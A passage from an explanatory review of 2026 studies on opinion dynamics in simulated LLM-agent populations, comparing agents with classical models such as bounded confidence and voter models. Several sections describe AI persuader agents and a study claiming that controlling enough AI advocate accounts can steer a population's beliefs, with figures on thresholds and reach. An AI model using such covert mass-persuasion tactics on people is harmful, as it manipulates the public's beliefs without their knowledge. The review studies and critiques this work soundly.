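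The researchers counted how often listeners moved toward the speaker instead of fitting an equation. Agents based on the Mistral model usually accepted arguments for the statement and refused arguments against it, whatever their own opinion. Their response therefore depended on which side the speaker took, whereas under bounded confidence it would depend on the distance between the two opinions. Llama agents accepted almost any argument when initial opinions were evenly spread.

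Populations that started with half the agents strongly in favour and half strongly against soon agreed with the statement. In a bounded-confidence model, these two camps would never have influenced each other. But the agents agreed with whichever statement they received, so some populations concluded that the ship was the same and others, given the opposite wording, concluded that it was different.

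In another test, 101 of the 140 agents started strongly opposed and the other 39 less strongly opposed. The Mistral agents still ended up mostly in agreement, while the Llama agents stayed opposed. Averaging and copying rules can't produce the Mistral agents' shift, because they can't create opinions outside the starting range. These agents presumably shifted by moving away from arguments they had rejected.

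### The effect of the network

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) repeated the ship debate on five networks of 100 agents. The networks ranged from one where agents had contacts only on the opposite side to one where they had contacts only on their own. They ran each setting ten times for 100 rounds and tracked the share of agents at each opinion, again without fitting a classical model.

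When Llama agents were split into two equal camps, they moved toward agreement within about 20 rounds if most of their contacts were in the other camp. They moved more slowly when they had more contacts in their own camp, and they stayed divided when the camps were separate. This matches Fennell and colleagues' finding that communities with few links between them can keep different opinions. Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions on any network.

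Cau and colleagues then added to each listener's prompt how opinions were distributed among its contacts. With this one addition, Gemma agents also began to change opinions, mostly on networks where agents with different opinions were connected.

In one setting, ten agents supported the statement and 90 opposed it. Llama agents still moved toward agreeing with it when each was connected only to agents on the opposite side. Each of the 90 opponents then heard only from the ten supporters, which gave the supporters influence far out of proportion to their number. Zealots in the voter model can gain influence in the same way when they are connected to everyone.

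### The language model's own leaning

When two agents converge, they may have persuaded each other, or both may have returned to an opinion that the language model learned in training. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) separated these explanations. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics, from vaccination to pizza and sushi, for five rounds. After each round, they asked each agent for its opinion on both a statement and its negation, because an agent that agrees with both shows a general tendency to agree.

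Across six language models, the model's own opinion on the topic generally influenced agents most, followed by the other agent's arguments. In the two most capable models, GPT-4o and Grok, the arguments tended to matter more. Llama's tendency to agree was about as strong as either influence. Most opinion change happened in the first round or two. Some agents had failed to adopt their assigned opinion when the discussion started.

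A leaning that all agents share has the same effect as a source that every agent hears in every round. This matters for tests of AI persuasion, because the simulation then contains a second source that the researchers did not intend to add. Suppose the agents lean toward b with weight λ_b, and a persuader at S has weight p. If starting opinions have no weight and the agents influence each other equally, the average settles at

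(λ_b × b + p × S)/(λ_b + p)

The table uses values close to Probine and colleagues' estimates for Llama on climate change (b = 0.84 and λ_b = 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale) and gives each persuader a weight of 0.05.

| Persuaders | Final average opinion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| One at 0 | 0.72 |
| One at 1 | 0.86 |
| One at 0 and one at 1 | 0.76 |

Without the leaning, the persuader at 0 would eventually bring everyone to 0, and the two opposed persuaders would produce an average of 0.5. A researcher who didn't know about the leaning would conclude that persuaders are weak and that arguments for the statement are much less effective than arguments against it.

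### One persuader or two

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which the persuaders were zealots. The networks had 18 to 42 agents, based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. In each run, the agents discussed one of 55 policy statements for ten rounds.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents moved at least 0.1 toward it in the four sparser networks, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. But agents that saw more of the persuader's messages did not consistently move further in the next round. Every run had at least one persuader, so the simulations don't show how far opinions would have drifted without one.

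When two persuaders took opposite sides, the average opinion ended close to the one the language model gave without any discussion, as the formula above predicts. Exposure did predict movement in these runs, and each additional message from one side was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 toward it, or about 0.5% to 1.4% of the gap for an agent at 0.5. The covert chatbot remarks that Velez and colleagues tested had a similarly small effect on people, about 1% of the gap per conversation. However, each agent saw around 50 messages from each persuader in ten rounds.

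### Eighty advocates among 200 agents

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever controls enough AI accounts can steer a population's beliefs. Its simulation had 200 agents with profiles based on real Reddit users, plus 80 AI advocates for the side that most of the agents opposed at the start. The table shows how many of the 200 held the advocated position after 50 rounds.

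| Topic and advocated position | Without advocates | With 80 advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues summarise the effect as 12.5 to 33.2 percentage points, but this range excludes feminism, where the advocates gained the equivalent of one agent. Even the largest effect is far below the voter model's prediction. The advocates made up 29% of all participants, and under that model, with one random contact per round and no committed opponents, they would have converted nearly everyone in 50 rounds.

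He and colleagues attribute the differences between topics to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak on capitalism and strong on feminism. Their figures don't support this explanation, because without advocates 89.4% of agents ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. The language model might instead be more willing to criticise capitalism than feminism, but they didn't measure its leanings separately.

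They also varied the number of advocates in the abortion simulations. Five or 20 advocates had no detectable effect, while 40 did, which puts the threshold between 9% and 17% of all participants. The binary agreement model has a threshold in this range, at about 10%, but it predicts that everyone converts once the share of advocates exceeds that level. An advocate's reach also mattered. In a separate simulation with 50 agents, a single advocate whose posts everyone saw raised opposition to abortion from 10.4% to 42.9%.

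Some of the effect lasted after the advocates left. When He and colleagues removed all 80 advocates after ten rounds, opposition ended only 1 point higher than it did with no advocates, compared with 5.5 points higher when they removed them after 30 rounds.

### Adding specialists

Agents can also change a population's opinion without trying to persuade anyone. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, mixed a general-purpose Llama model with 14 versions trained further on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or programming. In each run, 48 agents judged one of 20 statements about medical treatments to be correct, incorrect or neither. Before each of ten rounds, an agent saw only how many of its contacts agreed or disagreed, along with their job titles.

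Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus as the share of agents who gave the most common answer. Across 2,560 runs, this share rose over the ten rounds by 3 to 4 percentage points among general-purpose agents with different job titles, and by 17 to 19 points when the population included specialists. In an earlier summary of 1,280 runs, from July 2026, they reported that specialists more than doubled the shift.

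Populations with specialists shifted more, but they still ended with less agreement than the general-purpose populations because they started with a consensus of only about 70%. Most of the general-purpose populations were unanimous from the start, since all their agents were copies of one model. Giving these copies different job titles made them change their answers more often but had little effect on the overall consensus.

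A simple statistical model reproduced the consensus well by predicting each agent's next answer from its current answer and the shares of the three answers in the whole population. In populations with specialists, it scored about 92% on the study's measure of how closely the simulated consensus matched the original, compared with about 75% for a model that used only the agent's current answer. Using the shares among an agent's own contacts worked slightly less well, even though the agent had seen only its contacts' answers. This gives some support to the mean-field approximation.

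### How much depends on the prompt

The researcher sets ε and μ explicitly in a classical model, but in an agent simulation the prompt partly takes their place, and its effect is harder to predict. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* calls prompts "soft" parameters for this reason.

Small choices in the agents' instructions can determine the result. Gemma agents changed their minds only after learning their contacts' opinions, and agents in the ship debates accepted opposite conclusions depending on the wording. Probine and colleagues reminded each agent of its assigned opinion before every post, which may have altered the measured balance between the agents' own leanings and their contacts' influence.

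The researchers also added some conventional rules. In the ship debate on networks, when an agent rejected an argument, the program moved its opinion one point away from the speaker's. Experiments on people have found only weak evidence of such repulsion, so we can infer little about human groups from any division it produced in the simulation. Cau and colleagues did not test a version without this rule.

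Measuring opinions adds another source of error. Probine and colleagues compared their automatic scores with their own ratings of 100 posts about climate change and found a moderate correlation. The scores were less reliable for sceptical posts, which matter most for determining whether sceptics have changed their minds.

### Can agents stand in for people?

Few of these studies compared the agents' changes of opinion with people's. He and colleagues made a partial check with the Reddit data, which record how each user's stance changed over time. Agents with a user's profile reproduced these changes better than agents without one, with a difference from the real patterns of 0.17 compared with 0.26, where 0 is a perfect match. However, the check covered ordinary discussion and did not test whether 80 advocates would have moved the real users as far as they moved the agents.

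Evidence suggests that after a conversation with an AI, people's opinions mostly return toward where each person started. The agents that Probine and colleagues studied instead drifted toward one shared opinion, and their starting opinions had almost no weight. A population of such agents would tend to lose its disagreements even if nobody tried to persuade it. Researchers who used it to forecast a campaign's effect could mistake this drift for persuasion, or miss real persuasion in the opposite direction.

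A classical model that fits the agents well therefore summarizes well how those agents behave under those prompts, but it could still be wrong about people, because the fit depends on a leaning that a human population doesn't share. A poor fit is just as inconclusive about people. Mistral agents accepted arguments for the statement whatever the distance in opinion, which rules out a sharp cut-off for them, but the evidence against a cut-off in people comes from experiments such as the one by Takács and colleagues on Dutch students.

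The simulations are direct evidence about populations that actually consist of AI agents. Brockers and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, and Cau and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of language models developed shared conventions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of agents could suddenly adopt new norms.

To find out whether agents can represent people, researchers could repeat an existing human experiment with them. They could give agents the starting opinions and conversations from Hackenburg and colleagues' study, then check whether the agents' opinions shift by about 13 points on average and vary as much as the participants' did. The average shift would also have to fall to about 2 points after several months. This would be hard to reproduce with current designs, which run for 5 to 100 rounds and don't simulate any time away from the debate,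 when agents might forget it.
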